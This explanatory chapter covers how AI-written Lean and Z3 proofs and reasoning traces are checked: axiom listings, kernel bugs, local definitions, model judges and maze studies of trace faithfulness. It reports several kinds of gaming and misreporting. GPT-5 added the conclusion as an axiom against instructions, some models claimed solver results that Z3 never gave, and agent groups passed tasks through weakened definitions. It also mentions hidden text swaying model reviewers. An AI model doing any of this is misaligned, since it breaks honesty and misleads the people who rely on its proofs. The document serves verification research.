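An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The placeholder `sorry`, which LEAP uses for unfinished lemmas, relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier theorems. The axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are a standard part of Lean's logic, but any others in the list need an explanation.

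Searching the text of a proof for the word `sorry` is not enough. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms of every proof that compiled in their tests of three provers. One of these, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had produced many proofs of Putnam problems that passed both the compiler and a search for `sorry` but still depended on `sorryAx`:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Proofs that compiled | Of these, dependent on `sorryAx` |
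|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 |

These proofs were consistent with a known bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a suitable theorem. Under certain conditions, `apply?` left a placeholder without a warning. The bug distorted the comparison between budgets as well as the totals. With whole proofs, four times as many attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but the number of real proofs rose only from 9 to 10. The other two provers produced no such proofs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that the bug affected Lean versions before 4.20.0 and has since been fixed.

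The list of axioms also shows whether a proof relies on native evaluation, in which Lean saves time by compiling a calculation, running it and accepting the result. The proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference describes this as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics. But external checkers cannot verify such proofs, so anyone who wants an independent check has to rule out native evaluation from the start.

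A proof can depend on an unwanted axiom that the model didn't introduce. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 software verification tasks. With Lwin's framework, the model solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 88 when proofs could use just the three standard axioms. Some of the software projects already contained placeholders or native evaluation, and a new proof depends on these if it uses a lemma that does.

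Rute (2025) pointed out in a discussion among Lean users that the `#print axioms` command is user-interface code and may itself have bugs, and argued that a separate checker should track the axioms. Comparator applies its own list of permitted axioms.

### When the premises are axioms too

In a logic puzzle, the premises are axioms. For example, the puzzle states without proof that Karen watches every popular Netflix show. A list of axioms will therefore contain the puzzle's premises along with any that the model made up, and a tool needs a fixed list of premises to tell them apart.

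Kim and colleagues studied whether models take advantage of this freedom through what they call formalization gaming, where an unfaithful translation makes a proof succeed that would otherwise fail. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and ran each condition three times. In the first set of conditions, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in a single pass, and 87–99% of the outputs compiled.

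To encourage gaming, Kim and colleagues told the models which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false". A faithful translation should allow at most one of the two. Another version of the prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually gave up on a proof they could not find with a faithful translation, and reported failure in 40–76% of these runs. Across all the single-pass conditions, 124 proofs led to a wrong answer, but a model acting as judge found that 95 of these used a faithful translation. Kim and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic gaming. The hint did seem to have some effect, since about 35% of the wrong proofs written with it were unfaithful, compared with 16% of the others, but these are only 17 and 12 proofs.

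They then split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. In a second call, it received these and was told to leave them unchanged and write only the proof. GPT-5 broke this rule and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after an attempt at an honest proof had failed. A program could easily detect the added axioms by comparing the axioms from the two stages.

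DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its mistakes were in the first stage, where the comparison could not detect them. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion follows only with a further premise linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The axioms stayed the same in the second stage, the proof compiled, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, did not detect the mistranslation.

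That miss also weakens the finding that models rarely game the task in a single pass, which depends partly on the same judge. The judge may have overlooked other mistranslations. The two-stage design may also have caused some of the added axioms, because GPT-5 could not go back and correct a poor translation.

### Conclusions that need an unstated assumption

The opposite problem arises when a conclusion seems obvious but the text doesn't quite support it. *Know Your Limits* tested five models on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. The task was to decide whether a statement H follows from a clause P, contradicts it or does neither. In Z3, H follows from P if P and "not H" cannot both be true.

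One clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It doesn't follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state that purpose. The correct label is therefore "neither", though many readers would assume that the agreement states the purpose and choose "follows". When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by this strict standard, 89 changed from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither".

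The table shows how often three of the models made two kinds of error, as a share of all examples. The first figure in each cell is for the model answering directly in English, and the second is for Z3 working on the model's translation.

| Model | Accepted an unsupported conclusion | Withheld a supported one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% → 1.1% | 9.8% → 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% → 8.2% | 6.5% → 18.1% |
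| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% → 12.6% | 1.3% → 14.9% |

Z3 accepted far fewer conclusions that depended on unstated assumptions, but it also failed to accept more justified ones, often because the translation left out a necessary fact. Some of the drop in the first column comes from programs that gave no usable result, which made up 24% of DeepSeek's programs and 6–16% of the other two models'. All five models were 5 to 21 points more accurate when they judged the formal version themselves than when Z3 judged it. The correct answers were partly a matter of opinion, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of them.

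A result of "neither" from Z3 is therefore most useful as a signal to look for the missing assumption. The paper suggests using a solver to find the smallest set of additional assumptions that would change the result, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them.

Z3 cannot detect an assumption that the translation added. One model's formal version of a clause about returning materials on request included obligations that continue after the agreement ends, which the clause does not mention. The study rejected programs whose premises contradicted one another, but an invented premise that is consistent with the others would pass this test.

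The models sometimes reported a definite result when Z3 had not found one. The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 29% if invalid programs are excluded. A claim in the trace that the solver ran therefore cannot replace the solver's own output.

### Shortcuts hidden in definitions

A model can also change what a theorem means without adding an axiom. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents worked on 71 Lean tasks. The system accepted 34 of them because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. `#print axioms` would not reveal this, because a definition affects the statement's meaning, not which axioms its proof uses.

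Lwin gives an example with `IsGreatest`, Lean's term for the largest element of a set. If a model redefines it to require only that the element belongs to the set, a theorem that uses it looks the same but is much weaker. For instance, the heaviest load of parcels that the van can carry is 19 kg, but with the new definition a model could "prove" that it is 9 kg.

Lwin's framework, FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, rejects new definitions that change the meaning of a name in the original statement. It also computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that the stored proof is the one that passed. A second model, which is not shown how the first produced the proof, then compiles it again and looks for weakened statements. The framework accepted a proof for each of 672 Putnam problems at an average cost of $4.72, including $1.20 for review. Ten of the proofs needed a second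 round of review.

Comparing statements is only useful if the trusted statement is sound, and tools can find some of the errors in it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for common faults and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The programs produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the premises could never all be true. Half of the 398 were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The versions overlap, so these counts don't show what share of problems is faulty.

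Many of the warnings were about arithmetic. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. Suppose a model expresses the claim that all three parcels fit by saying that the spare capacity is not negative:

```lean
theorem all_fit : 0 ≤ 20 - (12 + 7 + 9) := by decide
```

Lean accepts this because it computes 20 − 28 as 0. The statement would be true for parcels of any weight. A program can flag the subtraction because it cannot show that the load is at most 20.

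Such faults can also make a prover look worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. One prover then solved 3 of the corrected versions, and another solved 2.

### Why a model judge is not a checker

These tools can compare two formal statements, but they cannot determine whether a formal statement means the same as an English question. Many systems use another language model to check this. That model has to interpret the English without fixed rules, which is the same problem that made English traces hard to check. It might also misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the trace, such as by applying the van's limit to each parcel separately, and then approve the wrong translation.

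Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models as judges on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was particularly weak at finding errors in the translation of a premise or goal, with an F1 score of 0.15. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Newer models may well do better, but for now such a judge is more useful for choosing which statements a person should read than for deciding which to accept.

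Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar data tend to do. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

They also cite findings that models favour their own output, and that hidden text in a submission can influence a model reviewer. Such influence is a particular risk for traces because a model judge reads the comments that a kernel ignores. A comment that calls a step "clearly valid" could affect the verdict. The free-text fields of a semi-formal language have the same problem. Removing comments before the judge sees the trace would help, although descriptive names could still mislead it.

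### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. A Lean (2026) presentation lists several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

In July 2026, researchers found two serious bugs in Lean's official kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program running in the same process could use this bug to prove anything, but the bug did not affect checks with comparator.

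The second was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a missing type check in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this bug could also make comparator accept an invalid proof.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains why in a text excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda had the type check that the official kernel lacked, but the old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both kernels' bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in the current version. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the code. A second kernel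 therefore protects much better if its developers wrote it from scratch and users keep both kernels up to date.

The next release fixed more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) says that some of them could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that even with several kernels, users still have to trust that Lean's logic is sound and that the checkers' developers implemented it correctly.

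The extra check is fairly quick. Kiota, another kernel written from scratch in Rust, needs about 37 minutes to check all of Mathlib, according to Lean's *Checker "kiota"*. It gave no verdict on the code for the Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs. Reports of independent checks should count missing verdicts separately from rejections. In Lwin's tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the independent checker gave a verdict on only 69 of the 100 software tasks, and accepted 63.

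## Checking a trace by reading it

A person may read a formal proof to confirm that its statement means the same as the question, which tools cannot settle. This requires reading only the statement and the definitions in it, which are usually short. Someone who wants to know why the conclusion holds, for instance to use the idea elsewhere, has to read the proof itself, which can be enormous.

Some languages make it easy to find the part that matters for the first task. In Lean, the statement comes before the proof. In the Z3 program for the parcels, a reader can focus on the lines that add constraints, and in PDDL on the domain and problem files. Python has no such separation. The faulty program that divided the total weight by the van's limit did not state the problem separately from the method, so a reader had to understand the whole program to find the mistake.

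### The size of the statements and the proofs

Ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 show how large the difference can be. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscripts total 249 pages. OpenAI released the Lean code with the statements in separate files.

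In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured these files in the public repository as it stood in late August. The proofs take up about 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. These figures are the researchers' own count, since OpenAI's announcement gives no file sizes. The statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, which later became the subject of a dispute, is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi call that an afternoon's reading for the right person.

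There are few such people, partly because the statement files define 218 terms of their own, and a specialist has to compare each one with its usual meaning. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters for cryptography, has 40 definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The file on multicolour Ramsey numbers has only three. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, because many people have already checked them. They do not report how many of the 218 terms Mathlib contains, so it is unclear how much of this work OpenAI could have saved readers.

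### How a local definition can mislead

This statement file for the parcels has one local definition:

```lean
def Delivers (parcels : List Nat) (plan : List (List Nat)) : Prop :=
  (∀ w ∈ parcels, w ∈ plan.flatten) ∧ (∀ trip ∈ plan, trip.sum ≤ 20)

theorem fewest_trips :
    (∃ plan, Delivers [12, 7, 9] plan ∧ plan.length = 2) ∧
    (∀ plan, Delivers [12, 7, 9] plan → 2 ≤ plan.length) := by
  sorry    -- the proof is in another file
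```

A plan is a list of trips, and each trip is a list of weights. The signs ∀, ∃ and ∈ mean "for every", "there is" and "is in". The theorem therefore states that some plan with two trips delivers the parcels and that no plan with fewer trips does.

The theorem is true, and it answers the question correctly. But `Delivers` requires only that every weight in the list appear somewhere in the plan. If there were three 11 kg parcels that needed three trips, a single trip with one of them would count as delivering all three, because the number 11 appears in the plan. Lean's library already has a suitable relation, `List.Perm`, which requires two lists to contain the same items the same number of times. A reader who knows `List.Perm` would understand the requirement immediately, without having to think of parcels with equal weights to find the flaw in `Delivers`.

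Kallel and El Louadi have drawn up a list of mismatches for readers to look for. These are five of them:

| Possible mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| The order of "for every" and "there is" | A bound in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture |
| A more convenient statement in place of the original | The same project's use of density in a finite container instead of density as a limit |
| A local definition in place of the library's | The 218 terms in OpenAI's files |
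| A narrower range of objects | A definition in the Connes file that may leave out some of the spaces it should cover |
| A home-made model of computation | The Turing machines in the closest vector file |

The first of these is easy to miss. The Kepler project proved that the density of a packing within a ball of radius r is at most

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r}$$

but its number c could be different for every packing, while the intended theorem has one c for all of them. For the van, it is the difference between "for every job, there is a number of trips that is enough" and "there is a number of trips that is enough for every job". The first is true as long as no parcel weighs more than 20 kg, and the second is false.

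A reader also has to check how much of a paper the formal statement covers. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which the theorem checked in Lean does not cover.

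### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Groups describe symmetries, and mathematicians use them to construct objects called von Neumann algebras. Different groups can produce the same algebra. Connes's rigidity conjecture was that this cannot happen for groups with two properties, the infinite conjugacy class condition (ICC) and Kazhdan's property (T). OpenAI's model disproved it with an infinite family of groups that have both properties and produce the same algebra.

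Within a day, a critique appeared online denying that the groups satisfy ICC. Kallel and El Louadi recount that a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it and that other readers found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique was still circulating in mid-September, when theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, quoted its abstract. The abstract mentions the critique's own two Lean proofs, also without `sorry`, and concludes that the conjecture "remains open".

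Lean cannot prove a statement and its negation unless its logic or a kernel has a flaw, so the two sides must have formalized different things. OpenAI's formal statement includes ICC as an explicit condition, and Kallel and El Louadi found that it defines ICC in the standard way. The kernel has therefore checked that the groups in the theorem satisfy this condition. The critique would have to show that some other definition in the file is wrong or that the kernel made a mistake. Much more likely, the critique's own Lean code describes something other than OpenAI's groups.

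Other work supports OpenAI's result. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) gives another counterexample and describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. The reference site MathWorld uses OpenAI's family to answer another question in the field. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, presents a counterexample in ordinary mathematics, so a specialist can check that the conjecture is false without reading Lean.

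Still, four weeks after the announcement, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly reported reading the 223 lines and confirming what they mean. OpenAI's records listed the review as "agent-reviewed", though people at the company may have read the statements too. Some participants in the debate asked language models which side was right.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and the result soon became part of the literature. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two cases. The May problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is much easier to state. The five mathematicians must also have seen the argument before the announcement, which gave them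 extra time to check it.

### Whether a proof needs readers

The debate about unread proofs is older than Lean. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against formally proving that computer programs work correctly. As Kallel and El Louadi summarize the argument, a theorem becomes trustworthy because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it over many years. A formal proof that a program is correct is too long and tedious for anyone to read, so it never goes through this process and does not deserve the same trust.

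The Riemann proof was accepted quickly even though nobody could yet explain it in full, which is strong evidence against part of this view. But mathematicians had been using the hypothesis for more than a century, and people had already examined Mathlib's version of it and Lean's kernels. The statement and the checker had therefore been through the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, and that seems to have been enough. The 218 definitions in OpenAI's August files had not been through that process.

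In 1988, James Fetzer made a different objection, that a formal proof establishes how formal objects relate to each other but not that they correspond to anything outside the formal system. He was writing about computer programs. A proof can show that a program gives the right output according to a model of the machine, but not that the physical machine behaves like the model. Similarly, a proof about `Delivers` does not establish that its definition describes what happens to real parcels.

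Kallel and El Louadi apply this to questions in English. Before a program could check that a formal statement means the same as a question, someone would have to write the question formally. They would then face the same problem of checking that a formal version matches the English, and adding more formal versions would only postpone that check.

Fetzer's argument shows that the last comparison cannot be formal. Kallel and El Louadi go further and conclude that a person has to make it. Model judges are not yet reliable enough to replace that person, but the argument does not rule out better ones.

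The practical reply to both objections is to minimize what a person has to read. Comparator does this with a separate statement file. Problems for Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization should likewise be ones that people can state mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus "a page or so" of additional setup. Fetzer's objection still stands, because someone has to compare even a small file with the question, but keeping the file small can make an otherwise impossible reading task feasible.

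Even when each check is feasible, checking many statements can take a lot of time. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find its August solutions cost roughly $2,000. Kallel and El Louadi expect a specialist to need days to check a statement like the one about Connes's conjecture. If each check takes three days, specialists would need about 470 days of work to check the statements of the roughly 156 complete Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October. Statements that use only Mathlib's definitions would take much less time.

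### Reading the proof for its ideas

A reader who trusts the formal statement may still learn very little from the proof. In *Almost all primes are partially regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave AxiomProver, Axiom Math's system, a new theorem about prime numbers, stated in ordinary language. The system returned a formal statement and a proof of about 3,500 lines, and the human authors then wrote a paper for mathematicians.

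A prime is "partially regular" if it does not divide the numerator of any of the first few Bernoulli numbers. Any prime that isn't partially regular must divide the product of those numerators. The product is large, but its size limits how many different prime factors it can have, so most primes are partially regular.

This outline is hard to see in the Lean file. More than 1,000 of its lines establish a consequence of a classical theorem that the paper just cites. The rest includes many steps that a mathematician would not write down, such as converting between kinds of numbers or checking side conditions. The system also tended to use whatever argument the library made convenient, even if it was not the clearest. The authors explain that they had to understand the code, reconstruct the ideas and then decide what to leave out, rather than just reformat it.

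Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026) describe the same difficulty in nearly the same words in *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models*. Two of the three also worked on the paper about primes, so their judgement in this second case is not fully independent.

Some of the difficulty comes from the way models write Lean. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, calls a formal proof readable if a person can understand it "without any more difficulty than a corresponding informal version". Tan argues that most model-written proofs are effectively unreadable because their definitions are awkward and their code is disorganized. As an alternative, Tan wrote Redhill, a library of proofs about sums of whole numbers, without help from language models.

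GPT-6 Astra had written most of a separate proof of a related result, and Tan rewrote it for Redhill. Several short expressions in the original have names. One of these, `a`, is a function that returns its input unchanged, so a reader who looks it up learns nothing. Elsewhere, the model derives a new fact in a long line when it could have rewritten an existing one with the tactic `rw`, and the reader could then have seen what kind of step it was. Tan recommends avoiding unnecessary names, choosing tactics that match the informal argument, and using definitions that other proofs can build on.

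The effort also uncovered mistakes in the published proof that Redhill follows. At one point, that proof assumes that a number shares no factor with 101 because 101 is prime and the number is larger. But the number could be a multiple of 101, and Tan gives a case where it is. Someone who only wanted the proof to pass Lean's checks could have found this mistake too, but Tan also simplified the surrounding argument so that later readers could follow it.

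Readable proofs take time to write. Tan began the library in February 2026 and finished the two main theorems in April. By comparison, Anthropic's models formalized all of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, though they used a lot of computing power. Tan makes a good case that models could write clearer Lean, but chose the examples to support it and did not test whether other people find Redhill easier to understand.

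### Linking prose to Lean

People can also use a formal proof without reading its code. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each step of a written proof to Lean, and illustrates it with the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. A reader can choose x with a slider, see each step with numbers filled in, and click a statement to find where the proof uses it. At x = 2, x² − 1 equals 3, which is prime, and the system marks the steps that fail. Lean calculates the values, and a language model writes the sentences around them.

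The researchers tested the system with 16 computer science students. Each student studied one pair of proofs with it and another pair as plain text with a chatbot. Afterwards, they answered questions from memory:

| Measure | Linked proof | Text and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness, from 0 to 3 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps placed correctly in an ordering puzzle | 59% | 64% |

The difference in correctness is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in the puzzle easily could be. An instructor who did not know which tool the students had used preferred the descriptions they wrote after using the linked proofs in 78% of comparisons for one pair of proofs and 90% for the other. The study suggests that worked examples and visible dependencies help students understand short proofs. It does not show that people understand Lean better than English, because the students did not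 have to read Lean.

It also does not measure how well people find errors, since the researchers did not plant any. A useful experiment for choosing a trace language would give readers the same faulty solution in English, Python and Lean and record how many errors they found and how long they took. Some of the errors should be in the translation, such as a limit of 28 kg instead of 20 kg, because a checker would catch a false step in Lean but not a mistranslation.

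The links can be wrong. For one of the study's proofs, the system recovered 19 of 22 dependencies between steps. In another test, the written proof factored n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the generated Lean proof substituted n = 2k + 1. Both methods work, but a reader who clicked on the English step would have seen evidence for the other method.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, which links whole papers to Lean projects. For each definition or theorem in a paper, LeanTrail selects up to 20 possible Lean counterparts. A language model judges whether any of them has the same meaning, and a separate program checks for unfinished proofs. The reader can then inspect the match and the rejected candidates. In one project, this revealed a theorem with the quantifier problem described above. Its constant should have been the same in every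 case.

On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail gave the right status about 92% of the time with either of two models. This accuracy is less useful than it sounds for finding which theorems are finished, because half of the items had no counterpart and only seven were completely formalized. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18% of the items LeanTrail reported as complete were not. With GPT-6 Sol, all such reports were correct, but LeanTrail recognized fewer than four of the seven on average. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm any item that LeanTrail reports as complete.

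### Turning Lean back into English

Asking a model to explain a formal trace is the easiest way to read it, but the English explanation can omit details the reader needs to confirm what a statement means. For the parcel theorem, the model might write, "Two trips are enough to deliver all three parcels, and one is not." This is clear and correct, but it leaves out the definition of `Delivers`, so a reader who relied on it could not notice that the definition fails for parcels of equal weight.

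An explanation of a proof also lacks the kernel's guarantee. The model may leave out a condition, or describe a familiar argument when the Lean code uses a different one. Even a faithful summary has to omit most of the steps, and no program can check whether it omitted an important one. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* shows how convincing such text can be. A mathematician working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had two models write an English account of some classic papers. A company formalizing the account then found a counterexample to one of its claims. The models were working from papers, but they could make the same kind of mistake when explaining Lean code.

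The risk is smaller for a reader who treats the explanation as a guide and works out the details independently. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, generally asks a model for the "big picture" of an AI-written paper instead of reading it directly, then tries to fill in the details and returns with questions when stuck. Kerr used this method to produce a new proof of one of OpenAI's October results, on a special kind of zero that could have disrupted the pattern of the primes. Other mathematicians and their models have been simplifying the same proof, and one version, by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, is three pages long.

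## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can pass every check and satisfy a careful reader without being causally faithful, because the model may have computed its answer before writing the steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) therefore gives two definitions of faithful reasoning. The weaker requires only that the steps and the answer be correct. The stronger requires that the answer change in the right way when someone replaces an intermediate step. Only the stronger definition can distinguish step-by-step reasoning from a justification for an answer the model already had.

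### Mazes with a checkable search

Large models are hard to study in this way because their traces are long, ambiguous and in English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers from scratch on a task where a program can check every step. Each problem is a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The model writes a search trace, then a path.

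The traces come from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It ranks each cell n by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly moves the cell with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. With the start at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), a trace could begin like this:

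```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
```

Each line gives an operation, the cell's coordinates, g and h. The checker carries out these operations on its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if any operation refers to a wall, creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects the trace if it leads to a different path from the one the model wrote.

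The main models had about 380 million parameters and each trained on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and others on mazes with randomly placed walls. The researchers trained a further set of models on mazes paired with their correct paths but with the search traces of unrelated mazes. The table shows how the models did on 1,000 new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

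| Training data | Wilson mazes solved | Valid traces among these | Random-wall mazes solved | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – | not reported | – |
| Correct traces and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

Writing a trace helped greatly, even when the trace was for the wrong maze. Models trained on swapped traces wrote only invalid traces, yet they solved more mazes than models trained on correct ones. Training on a mix of the two was worse than training on either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent training data matters more than correct traces.

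Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid search. Across all five types of test maze, about 8% of the Wilson model's responses contained a valid A* search that led to a different path from the one the model gave.

Validity fell further on harder mazes. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes of this difficulty, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of those solutions (about 42 of 81) had valid traces.

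### More correct answers, fewer valid traces

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the models' answers. The model for random-wall mazes went from solving 56.2% of them to solving 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. All of the improvement came from solutions with invalid traces, which rose from about 11% of all mazes to 50%, while solutions with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%.

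The Wilson model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while trace validity stayed at 97–98%. Reinforcement learning on answers alone can therefore make traces less valid, but doesn't always. The choice of reward also matters, since PRoSFI raised the share of sound reasoning by rewarding verified steps.

### What the mazes leave open

The swapping experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace that has nothing to do with its problem. This fits the view that the extra tokens help by providing more computation. The experiment does not show that the models trained on correct traces ignored what they wrote, because models with different training may solve mazes in different ways. To find out, the researchers would have had to change a step in a trace from one of those models and let the model continue.

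The validity measure is also very strict, because a single mistake makes a trace invalid. At five tokens per operation, the longest traces contain about 850 operations. If errors were independent, a model that made one mistake in every 1,300 operations would write a fully valid trace of that length only about half the time. Under the same assumption, longer traces alone would have lowered validity from 87.9% to roughly 78%. Validity fell further than that, so the model must also have made errors more often on the harder mazes.

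Chance also has some effect on the results. A second training run with different starting weights solved 64.9% of the random-wall mazes, and its reported trace validity was 58.9%, compared with 81.1% in the first run. The validity figures for the second run are so close to its accuracy figures that they may be shares of all mazes rather than of solved mazes. If so, 91% of the solutions had valid traces.

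It is also unclear whether the results apply to models that already know a human language. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in simple English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with their other findings, but the content of the traces seems to have mattered more here:

| Training data | Wilson mazes | Long-corridor mazes | Cave-like mazes |
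|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces and paths | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces and correct paths | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Swapped traces were no better than no traces on any of these mazes, and they were much worse on the cave-like ones. Correct traces clearly helped in the mazes with long corridors. Mazes are only one kind of problem, and this model may have seen some before, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that a trace's content is irrelevant in larger models.

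### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the maze experiments, cite those experiments to argue that people should stop treating traces as a record of thinking. One example is the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote in its traces, which DeepSeek presented as a moment of insight. A person who says "aha" has usually just understood something, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that in the model, the only change between the steps before and after the word is that the text is one token longer.

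They suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

Training teaches the model to produce such text for itself, and under this account A need not make sense to a person. Similarly, strings of apparent nonsense can make models ignore their safety training.

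People also tend to read a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. In one test, the researchers gave a model trained on Wilson mazes 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* would solve almost immediately. The model solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite their own study, in which people who saw traces or summaries of them became more likely to accept wrong answers.

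They claim that traces *need not* mean what they appear to mean, and the maze experiments support this well. Whether a particular model uses a particular trace is a separate question. They accept that tool calls are an exception, because a tool call has to make sense to a program outside the model. The best reply to their argument builds on this exception.

### When an interpreter computes the answer

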